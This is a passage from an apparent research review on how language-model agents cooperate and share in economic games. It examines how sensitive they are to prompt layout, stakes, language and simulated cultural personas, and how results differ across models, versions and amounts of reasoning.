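For three of the four models, the layout of the persona mattered far more than describing defection as exploitation. GPT-5.2's agents cooperated 98% of the time when the persona was written in sentences and 23% when it was in bullet points. The two versions also differ slightly in content. The list ends with a separate instruction to "stay strategic and competitive", while the sentences mention staying competitive only in passing. That may have emphasized competition more, but it is a poor reason for a cooperative agent to become mostly uncooperative.

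Part of the difference came from the agents' reactions to each other. Against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, the same change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. When two copies play each other, if one becomes slightly more willing to defect, it can provoke the other to retaliate, and the retaliation then continues through the remaining rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive to layout when they played copies of themselves, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was less sensitive.

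The descriptions of the game are also not equally fair. Calling defection the riskier move is misleading, because defecting earns 1 or 5 points and cooperating earns 0 or 3, so defection has both the better worst case and the better best case. A model that cooperated more after reading this description might have believed it instead of checking the payoffs, which would be a reasoning failure rather than a change of norm.

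### Neutral rewordings and the order of options

Earlier dictator games had shown how much models differ in their sensitivity to wording. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and gave each one to eight models ten times. Most models typically split the money evenly. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely departed from an even split, whatever the wording, amount or unit. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic and gave away much more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin".

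Einwiller and colleagues also changed the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before any user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference. DeepSeek's long prompt for its own chatbot made several models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, more generous, but Anthropic's long prompt had no clear effect. An agent's generosity in a test without a long system prompt may therefore not carry over to a product built on the same model.

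Each model in the study answered in free text and then converted its own answer into amounts. This is a weakness, because some of the apparent inconsistency might come from conversion errors.

The order of the options can also matter. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a standard six-question questionnaire that measures how much weight someone gives to another person's earnings. Each question offers nine ways to divide points with that person. Listing the nine options in reverse made the models look more selfish on average, although GPT-5.4 looked less selfish. GPT-5.4 was also especially sensitive to its role. With the options in their usual order, it looked self-interested when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose.

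The same models were much steadier in the centipede game, where minor changes of wording made little difference to how they played. In this game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop and keep 75% of a growing pot or pass and let it grow. In one version, passing at the last turn leaves both players with nothing, and in the other it splits the pot equally. People played the two versions differently, but most models played much the same way in both. As with GPT-3.5, their stability partly reflects a failure to respond to the game. Saponara and colleagues ran all eight models with reasoning switched off, so the same models might respond more to the rules with reasoning switched on.

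### Which changes count against a model

Reversing a list or writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" gives an agent no reason to share more or less, so any effect on sharing counts against the model, even if it is generous on average. Experimenters can cancel out the effect of order in their measurements by shuffling the options, as Affonso does, but a deployed agent will see its options in one particular order, which can still affect its choice.

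Human experiments suggest a way to check whether an agent uses a moral label or a story about friends to predict what others will do. The experimenter keeps the label but tells the agent what the other player has already chosen. In people, the effect of the name disappeared in such games. If a model still cooperates more in the "Community Game" after being told that its partner has defected, it is not using the name to predict the partner's choice. It may be following a norm that it associates with the word, or just continuing the text in a friendly tone.

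Asking models what they expect the other player to do would also help, as Abraham and Krčál did with people. If a model expects more cooperation in a Community Game, it has at least a coherent reason to cooperate more, but that reason is missing if its choice changes and its expectation doesn't.

The newer results weaken the defence that models mostly react to meaning. Bin Tareaf found that changing the content affected small models far more often than changing the form did, but in Ye and colleagues' experiments the largest effects came from a change almost entirely of form. The two studies used different models and games, so they don't settle which kind of sensitivity is more common. Experimenters have to test both, because the behaviour of a model like Claude Haiku 4.5 can barely change with moral language and still depend heavily on bullet points.

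### Larger sums of money

Multiplying every payoff by the same number also doesn't change the best choice for a player who cares only about expected money. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game thinks that an offer of 40% of the sum has a 95% chance of being accepted and an offer of 20% has a 60% chance. With $10 to divide, offering 40% earns an expected $5.70 and offering 20% earns $4.80. With $10,000, both figures are 1,000 times larger, so 40% is still the better offer. The size of the sum doesn't change the best offer in Fehr and Schmidt's model either, because the lowest offer that an inequality-averse responder accepts is a fixed share of the sum.

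People may see the two games differently, because a responder who refuses a 20% offer gives up $2 in the small game and $2,000 in the large one. If responders accept the $2,000 offer 90% of the time, the proposer's expected earnings from making it are $7,200. A proposer who predicts such a high acceptance rate has good reason to offer a smaller share when the stakes are high, even if they are no less fair-minded.

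In an experiment in villages in northeast India, 916 participants played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders became less likely to reject low offers. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) cites a warning that the experiment's sample may be too small to show how people in general respond. The experiment's instructions also told proposers that the smallest possible offer would earn them the most if responders cared only about money, which helps explain why the average offer was only 19%.

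Large stakes don't eliminate cooperation. *A Public Dilemma* analyses a television show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large prizes. They cooperated 40% of the time, close to the 37% typical of one-shot laboratory games, though the audience may have encouraged them to behave well. In 117 games from another show, prize size did not significantly predict how people played.

### How models respond to larger sums

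Polachek and colleagues gave the Indian instructions to ten models and added an even larger sum of 200,000 rupees. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45% for GPT-5.1. Only five of the ten models consistently or almost consistently offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer, than in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot.

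Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that it may weigh the value of the stakes, but a simpler possibility is that it offered roughly the same small amount each time. A proposer who always offers one rupee gives 5% of 20 rupees, 0.5% of 200 and 0.05% of 2,000. Averaged over the four sums in the Indian experiment, that comes to 1.4%, not far from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2%. One rupee was also DeepSeek-R1's most common offer.

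Most of the other models' offers went up and down with no steady trend. Their reactions to other details are also hard to justify. Nine models offered less if the prompt mentioned that they already had 493 rupees, although the effect was very small for three of them, whereas money that people had earned beforehand made no significant difference in the Indian experiment. Seven models offered more when the researchers added a sentence telling them to respond as if they were human, even though the prompt already began with that instruction.

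Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 for six mostly small models. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or an AI. The table shows the average offer and how much it changed, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in the sum.

| Model | Average offer | Change per tenfold increase |
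|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | −9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | −13.2 |

On average, four models offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, as people did in India, but their behaviour varied widely. When the DeepSeek model played for itself against another AI, its offers fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. In the other three combinations of players, the sum made almost no difference. Gemma 3 did the opposite when advising a person facing an AI. It recommended offering almost nothing out of $10 but most of $10,000, a pattern for which human experience suggests no obvious reason.

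Three of the models would also accept a smaller share as responders when the sum was larger, which again matches the direction of the human results. GPT-5 mini would accept practically any offer whatever the sum, so the minimum share it would accept could hardly fall.

### What a stake means to a player that isn't paid

A person who turns down $2,000 gives up real money, while a model that does so only writes a different number. Unless the money belongs to somebody, varying the stakes in an experiment on a model is another test of wording, because only the digits change. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* therefore counts any effect of changing the stakes as a violation.

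That standard is too strict when the other player is a person, because the size of the sum helps to predict what that person will accept. An agent could therefore lower its ultimatum offers for purely strategic reasons. Recipients in the dictator game can't refuse, so if an agent's share of giving also falls there as the sum grows, its generosity itself depends on the amount. Human dictators tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums, so people's generosity depends on the amount to some extent. But in Einwiller and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash became more generous as the amount grew.

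Who owns the money can affect a model's offer more than the amount at stake. For small sums, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% when it played for itself, but advised a person in the same position to offer about 20%. A model loses nothing by being generous with imaginary money of its own. Its advice to the person is better evidence of how it would handle a real negotiation, because its choice there would make someone richer or poorer.

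But lower offers didn't always help the client. GPT-5 mini advised people to offer other people about 4% on average. If people reject anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, clients who followed this advice would have lost about 92% of what they could have earned. The DeepSeek model advised clients facing an AI to offer about 10%, which a copy of itself would have refused at every level of stakes. That mistake costs the client a few dollars when $10 is at stake and thousands when $10,000 is, though the model's own situation is the same in both cases.

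## Language, culture and simulated members of other societies

Translating a prompt rewords the game without changing the payoffs, but it also gives the agent a clue about who is playing. An agent given instructions in Vietnamese may infer that the other players are Vietnamese and have their own idea of a fair split.

Researchers study how culture affects AI agents by translating the prompt, telling the model where another player comes from, or instructing it to act as a member of a particular society. These methods test different things, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable.

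Suppose an agent playing the ultimatum game splits $10 evenly when its instructions are in English but keeps $7 when the same instructions are in Punjabi. Either its idea of fairness depends on the language or it understands the game less well in one of them. If the experimenter instead tells it in English that the responder is Machiguenga, a lower offer may be good strategy, because the Machiguenga rarely refused low offers. If the experimenter tells it to play as a Machiguenga farmer, its offer shows at most what it believes about the Machiguenga, not what it treats as fair itself.

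Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared translation with role-play on 600 requests for advice about colleagues, friends, partners and relatives. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each question in twelve languages other than English, and in English as a "native speaker" of each language. The personas used friendlier words but gave less concrete advice than the models did in the other languages. When the models had to choose a course of action, the personas also recommended confrontation more often. Won and Hu didn't ask real speakers, so neither set of answers necessarily resembles what they would say. But testing only a Korean persona doesn't show how a model treats people who write to it in Korean.

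### The same game in another language

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports the largest of the language experiments on games. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in one of five languages. The prompt cast them as suspects under interrogation who had to keep their penalties low. The researchers ran ten versions of the game, multiplying the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows each model's cooperation rate as a percentage, averaged over the ten versions. Each figure covers 400 games.

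| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 57 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80 | 66 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 71 | 73 | 76 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46 | 37 | 47 | 46 | 42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 80 | 84 | 60 | 59 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less in Vietnamese than in any other language tested, while Grok 4.20 cooperated more. If Vietnamese text had taught all the models the same norm, a Vietnamese prompt should have moved them in the same direction. Language alone accounted for only 1.5% of the variation among the study's averages, and particular pairings of model and language accounted for another 17%.

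Language also changed how much the size of the penalties affected cooperation. In English, Grok 4.20 cooperated 14% of the time with the smallest penalties and 100% of the time when they were 1,000 times larger. In Chinese, its cooperation rate stayed between 39% and 77%. Qwen3-235B's rate in French varied by only 8 percentage points.

Some of these differences may come from mistakes in the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that mistook the penalties for rewards would do better by cooperating whatever its partner did, so some of the cooperation in those two languages could come from misreading the game. The researchers kept the mistakes because they were reusing published templates, and they don't attribute any of the differences to culture. The English, French and Vietnamese versions don't have this problem, yet which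 of those languages produces the most cooperation still varies by model.

A single adjective may also affect how often agents cooperate. The researchers told half of the agents that they were cooperative and the other half that they were selfish. Qwen3-235B cooperated 7% of the time when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. The researchers think the most likely reason is that a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police. If so, a translator's choice of word for "cooperative" could change a model's score without changing its norms.

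*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) ran a public goods game in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Three copies of a model played ten rounds, and in each round every agent either put 10 units into the pool or kept them. Agents with a selfish persona almost never contributed in either language. Agents with a cooperative persona contributed more often in English, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap and Mistral Large had almost none. Each condition had only six to ten runs, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

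The same study shows how easily cultural explanations can be fitted to opposite results. Its main text reports that agents in a prisoner's dilemma leaned towards defection in Vietnamese, and suggests that English prompts carry clearer cues about fairness. Its appendix reports that, in the same game, English produced the most defection and Vietnamese the most unconditional cooperation, and attributes this to individualist and collectivist writing in the training data. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matching experiments with people, so the study cannot settle which account is right. The agents may also have misunderstood the task. When the penalties were very small and the prompt was in Vietnamese, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have tried to maximise its penalties.

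Language can also affect how agents haggle. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) paired four models from 2024 or earlier in an ultimatum game that allowed several rounds of negotiation, with 360 games in each language.

| Language | Average opening offer, out of 100 | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84% |
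| Punjabi | 38.0 | 87% |

Opening offers were significantly lower in Punjabi than in the other three languages. The pattern held when Sinha and colleagues twice reworded the instruction about language, and when they wrote it in the language itself. Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English.

But the comparison with English isn't quite fair. The English-speaking agents got no instruction about language, while the others were told to "speak and bargain only in" Punjabi, for example, and to "negotiate accordingly". That may have encouraged them to haggle, which would explain why negotiations took longer in all three Indian languages, but not why agents opened lower in Punjabi than in Hindi. Sinha and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about how real Punjabi speakers negotiate.

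### Synthetic members of six societies

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, used role-play to imitate the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché and Orma, all peoples from the cross-cultural experiments. They also imitated the Yanomami of the Amazon, for whom they found no game experiments. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that most participants in psychology experiments come from.

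For each people, a program searched the web for what characterises them, collected the text of the top results and picked out the most relevant passages. GPT-4 condensed these into a profile covering subjects such as kinship, values and the economy. The researchers put the profile at the start of a prompt for GPT-3.5 and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe.

The synthetic agents answered yes or no to each of eleven splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, instead of naming an amount to give. The researchers asked each question 100 times. For example, they asked a synthetic Hadza proposer whether it would offer $6 out of $10.

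González Bonorino and colleagues conclude that the agents qualitatively resemble the real peoples where data exist. The next table compares the agents' ultimatum offers with those in Henrich and colleagues' first phase. The synthetic figure is the average of all splits that proposers agreed to offer. The last column shows how often synthetic responders refused offers of 10% to 30%.

| Society | People's average offer | Synthetic proposers' average | Low offers refused by synthetic responders |
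|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 54% |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 77% |
| Tsimane | 37% | 56% | 68% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 72% |
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 73% |
| Yanomami | no data | 46% | 91% |

Real people's average offers differ by 22 percentage points across the five societies with data, while the synthetic averages differ by only 4. The real Machiguenga made some of the lowest offers on record, but their synthetic counterparts accepted an even split more often than any other group and accepted a 60% offer three times out of four.

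The match is a little better for refusals. The Hadza refused low offers more readily than most of these peoples, and the synthetic Hadza also refused more than the other four synthetic groups with data, though only the difference from the Machiguenga was statistically significant. The synthetic groups' overall refusal rate is also far too high. The real Tsimane refused no offers in that phase, while the synthetic Tsimane refused most low offers and turned down offers of the entire sum 44% of the time. González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect growing contact with markets, which would make the agents behave more like Western participants. That can't explain why the synthetic Orma refused 46% of even splits.

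The dictator results are hard to interpret. Across the six groups, synthetic dictators rejected 97% of the splits, including nearly all the equal ones. A real dictator has to choose some division, but an agent that answers one question at a time can reject every division without ever showing which it prefers. The researchers describe the Yanomami agent as close to purely selfish because it accepted a split in only 4 of 1,100 answers. But 99 times out of 100 it also refused to keep everything, the one split a selfish dictator should accept.

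The synthetic Machiguenga and Tsimane agreed to give nothing about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for the synthetic Aché. González Bonorino and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents reproduce the greater self-interest of peoples who cooperate mainly within the family. But they found no dictator experiments with the real Machiguenga or Aché, so that part of the pattern can't be checked against real behavior. Where such data exist, the agents put the groups in the wrong order. The real Hadza gave less than the real Tsimane as dictators, but the synthetic Hadza agreed to give nothing only 7% of the time, compared with 21% for the synthetic Tsimane.

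The study's human benchmark needs checking, because it lists the Orma's average ultimatum offer as 31%. In Henrich and colleagues' data, the Orma offered an average of 44% in the ultimatum game and gave 31% in the dictator game.

### Would a closer match show understanding?

A model that imitates a society more accurately might still be repeating published results. Books, articles and textbooks have discussed the fifteen-society project for two decades, so a model's training data may have included the finding that the Machiguenga make low offers. The profiles drew on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*, which could also have included the results. If a model repeated them, its answers would seem to reflect an understanding of how Machiguenga life shapes their sense of fairness, but it would fail on a people nobody had studied.

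This objection applies more to simulations that match human results than to those that don't. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) points out that contaminated training data should push a simulation towards the human results, so contamination can't easily explain a mismatch. GPT-3.5's simulated Machiguenga were generous despite whatever its training data contained about the real Machiguenga, so the model seems neither to have recalled the human result nor to have worked it out.

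A fair test would compare synthetic agents with human results that don't exist yet. González Bonorino and colleagues themselves propose that researchers build the profile of an unstudied people, record the agents' choices, and only then run the game in the field. Such tests are rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which had compared a model's predictions with human answers on new scenarios. Even in a new scenario, a model may recognise that it is in an experiment and adjust its answers, as *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns.

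It is also unclear whom a profile represents. Real Hadza camps played quite differently from each other, but the synthetic Hadza all shared one profile, and repeating each question 100 times doesn't reproduce those differences. The researchers acknowledge that the profiles come mostly from outsiders' writing and suggest using songs and stories from the peoples themselves.

Adding a long profile may also change a model's play for reasons unrelated to culture, since Einwiller and colleagues found that the system prompt significantly affects how models behave in dictator games. A control group of agents with equally long profiles of an unrelated subject, such as a landscape, would help separate the effect of culture from the effect of adding a long profile.

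González Bonorino and colleagues reply to such criticism that their method is meant for piloting studies and generating hypotheses, not for replacing fieldwork. That is a reasonable defence of using it to find ambiguous instructions before an expensive trip, although people and GPT-3.5 may misunderstand different sentences. The defence is weaker for generating hypotheses, because a researcher who had used these agents to plan the first Machiguenga study would have wrongly expected offers of more than half and frequent refusals. A better model may not fix this, since the team also got comparable results with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players.

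### Whose norms a model starts from

A model given no persona still has defaults, which may suit some people better than others. Atari and colleagues (2023) reported in *Which Humans?* that a model's default answers resembled those of some populations more than others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) found the same for five models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to the values of WEIRD populations, and BLOOM, a model with extensive multilingual training, was the furthest away. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues had models invent people to fit the answers to a personality questionnaire, and the invented people were disproportionately young, educated, white and Western.

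*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, with users from ten countries. Two other models rated how individualist each piece of advice was, that is, how far it put personal choice ahead of duty to family or authority. On a scale from 1 to 5, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, all three models gave more group-minded advice than the surveys would predict. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models have learned an outdated stereotype of Japan.

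The average gap is hard to interpret because it subtracts a survey score from a model's rating of advice, and a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. The models were strongly individualist about marriage and women's careers but more deferential than survey respondents about challenging a manager, which suggests that their default is not uniformly Western.

This evidence concerns opinions and advice, so we can't infer from it how an agent would divide money. It also doesn't show that models apply English norms in every language. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt and that English did not set a common pattern.

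### Respect for local norms, or unequal treatment?

Some variation between languages may be desirable. Among the Au and Gnau, a large gift can leave the receiver with an awkward debt, so an agent that insisted on generosity there could do harm. Judging by the evidence about defaults, a single standard for everyone would probably favour rich Western countries. On this view, an agent that adjusts to its users' norms treats them with respect.

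The opposing view is that people don't choose their norms by choosing a language. Two sisters might report the same damage to the same insurer, one in English and one in Punjabi. If the insurer's AI agent makes a lower first offer to the sister who writes in Punjabi, she loses money because of a guess about her culture and may never find out. The guess may also be poor, since people who share a language can live in very different societies.

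Part of the disagreement is about what equal treatment means. The sisters' complaint depends on the idea that an agent should make everyone the same offer. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* uses a different ideal, in which a model's answers are equally close to people's values in every country. An agent could meet that standard only by giving different answers in different countries. The sisters' insurance policies entitle them to the same compensation, so identical offers seem right. Local custom should matter much more when an agent is dividing a shared harvest.

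Calling a difference culturally sensitive implies that it follows the norms of the people affected. The most direct test would be to run the same translated game with people who speak each language. If Punjabi speakers made lower opening offers than Hindi speakers by a similar amount, the agents' lower offers in Punjabi could reflect a real norm. None of the studies that translated games included this comparison, so their results can't support the claim that the differences are culturally sensitive.

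An experimenter can also tell the agent where everyone lives and what they consider fair, and then change only the language. An agent that had been using language as a clue to local norms should no longer need it. Jeripity Venkata ran part of this test on advice, stating the user's country in both the English and the local-language prompts. In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.14 points less individualist, Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's didn't differ significantly. Because Claude and Gemini were already more individualist than the survey results, the local language brought Claude closer to local values and took Gemini further away. Both shifts were small, but Claude's could be mistaken for cultural sensitivity.

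Agents may play differently in another language because they understand the game less well in it, and comprehension questions would help to rule this out. If an agent can say in English what each player earns from every outcome but makes mistakes in Vietnamese, its different play in Vietnamese is a defect in the product. Sinha and colleagues' Gujarati games would be worth checking this way. Opening offers were as high as in English, but about 16% of negotiations failed, compared with 7% in English, leaving both sides with nothing. Gujarati speakers may expect more from a bargain than English speakers do, or the agents may have negotiated badly in Gujarati.

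## Differences between models, versions and amounts of reasoning

Two agents given the same prompt in the same language can still play very differently if they run on different models. If the gap is wide enough, the answer to whether AI agents share fairly depends on the model, just as the answer for people depends on their society.

### Twenty-five models in the same games

Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games in 51,906 trials. In some kinds of game, the models were hard to tell apart. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 in coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices. Scores for strategic depth, which reflect how many steps of other players' reasoning a model anticipates, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

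The 25 cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.5, compared with 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth.

The human average of 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas falls near the middle of the models' range, but the figures are only loosely comparable because the models' rates pool ten different games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. One of those games is the El Farol bar game, in which going to a bar is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of the players go, and staying home isn't obviously the kind choice.

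The models also faced different opponents, because the nine stronger ones played only against fixed programs. This exaggerates some of the differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of the rounds that followed an opponent's cooperation, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 68.5%. Both rarely cooperated after an opponent defected, but Haiku's opponents had defected in half of the preceding rounds, compared with 28% for Opus. Over all rounds after the first, Opus cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku 37%. If Opus had responded to cooperation and defection at the same rates but met as many defections as Haiku did, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time. This correction probably goes too far, because some of those defections were retaliation for Haiku's own.

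Bad company can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability does. The cooperation rates of Anthropic's four larger models lie within 2.5 percentage points of each other, but those of OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%. Across all 25 rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation, while random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. Knowing the developer therefore helps predict how a model cooperates, but not well enough to replace testing it.

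### What happens in the last round

Affonso's figures for the ten-round games show which models changed course in the last round, when the strategic reasons to cooperate were gone.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
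| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

The change from round nine to round ten is more informative than the level in round ten, which also depends on how the opponents have been playing. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost completely stopped cooperating in round ten, while Opus 4.6 carried on as before. If about 59% of Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in round nine, its usual tendency to return cooperation and punish defection would produce the 57% cooperation rate that Affonso observed in round ten.

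Opus 4.6's written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round, which fits Affonso's suggestion that the model values cooperation for its own sake. Another possible explanation is that it doesn't reason backwards from the end. That would be a surprising failure, because defecting in the last round takes only the first step of backward induction, which is to notice that no round follows and that defecting gives a higher payoff.

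Some models seem to miss the selfish argument for keeping their tokens in the final round. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Even when the prompt announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. It contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more, out of 20, when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that the models react to the type of game but not to their position in it, and suggests that larger models may react to both. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Qwen agent spelled out the selfish argument when it kept its tokens in the last round, so at least one open model can make it.

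There is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can see the advantage of defecting. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in games played once, which resemble a last round without a history, and Sonnet 4.5 consistently defected. In Affonso's games it cooperated in 32% of last rounds, but the sample prompt that Affonso prints states the payoffs without setting a goal. So Sonnet 4.5 probably wasn't cooperating there because it failed to see that defecting would earn more points. It seems to adopt a cooperative goal when the prompt doesn't set one, and to drop that goal when told to maximise its own points.

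The phrase "for its own sake" is therefore too strong for Sonnet 4.5, at least if it means a value that survives a contrary instruction. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.6. A direct test would be to ask Opus 4.6 in round ten whether another round follows and which option earns the most, then let it choose. If it answered both questions correctly and still cooperated, the rival reading would be wrong.

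### Shifts between versions

Affonso also compared successive versions of the same developers' models. The table gives their cooperation rates, with older models on the left.

| Product line | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| OpenAI Nano | | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1, 53.7% | GPT-5.3, 23.0% | GPT-5.4, 48.4% |
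| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5, 28.5% | Gemini 3, 56.8% |
| Google Pro | | Gemini 3, 56.2% | Gemini 3.1, 35.7% |

In Affonso's main OpenAI series, the cooperation rate falls from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but Nano models are smaller than Mini models. Between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, the rate still falls from 50.3% to 6.3%. Affonso warns that a company making that upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Upgrading to GPT-5 Mini would raise defection from about 50% to 94% of choices, which is slightly less than double.

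The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro, although cooperation had been rising across Google's Flash models. The two GPT models and two Pro models all played against the same set of fixed programs. A company that tests an agent's cooperation therefore has to repeat the test after every update, including minor ones.

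The reasons for the shifts are unknown because developers change many things between versions. Reasoning is one possible cause. OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models that reason before they answer, though Affonso lists them among the models without a thinking mode.

### Reasoning and generosity

Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. They proposed that people cooperate intuitively, and that reflection lets them suppress this impulse and act selfishly. This interpretation is still disputed, partly because people who decide quickly may differ in other ways from people who decide slowly.

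In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether reasoning makes language models less cooperative. They first gave GPT-4o a one-shot, four-player public goods game in which it could contribute everything or nothing and the experimenter doubled the pool. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. Five or six steps of reasoning cut that rate by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

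However, GPT-4o wrote the list of reasoning steps itself, and in the example Li and Shirado describe, the last step includes ensuring its self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal in those steps rather than from the extra reasoning.

They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials per game. The dictator column shows the average share given away, and the other two show how often the models cooperated.

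| Models, without and with reasoning | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Giving fell with reasoning in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it switches thinking on within one model, while o1 and GPT-4o also differ in training. Among the pairs that started with high giving in the two cooperation games, Claude also had by far the smallest drops. Much of the collapse in the other pairs might therefore come from how developers trained the reasoning models. Reasoning also affected how readily models punished unfair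 players, though not always in the same direction.

Li and Shirado then mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. GPT-4o responded by giving less, while o1 gave somewhat more than it did in all-o1 groups. Cooperation in these mixed groups started at 57.5% and ended below 50%.

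### Later tests

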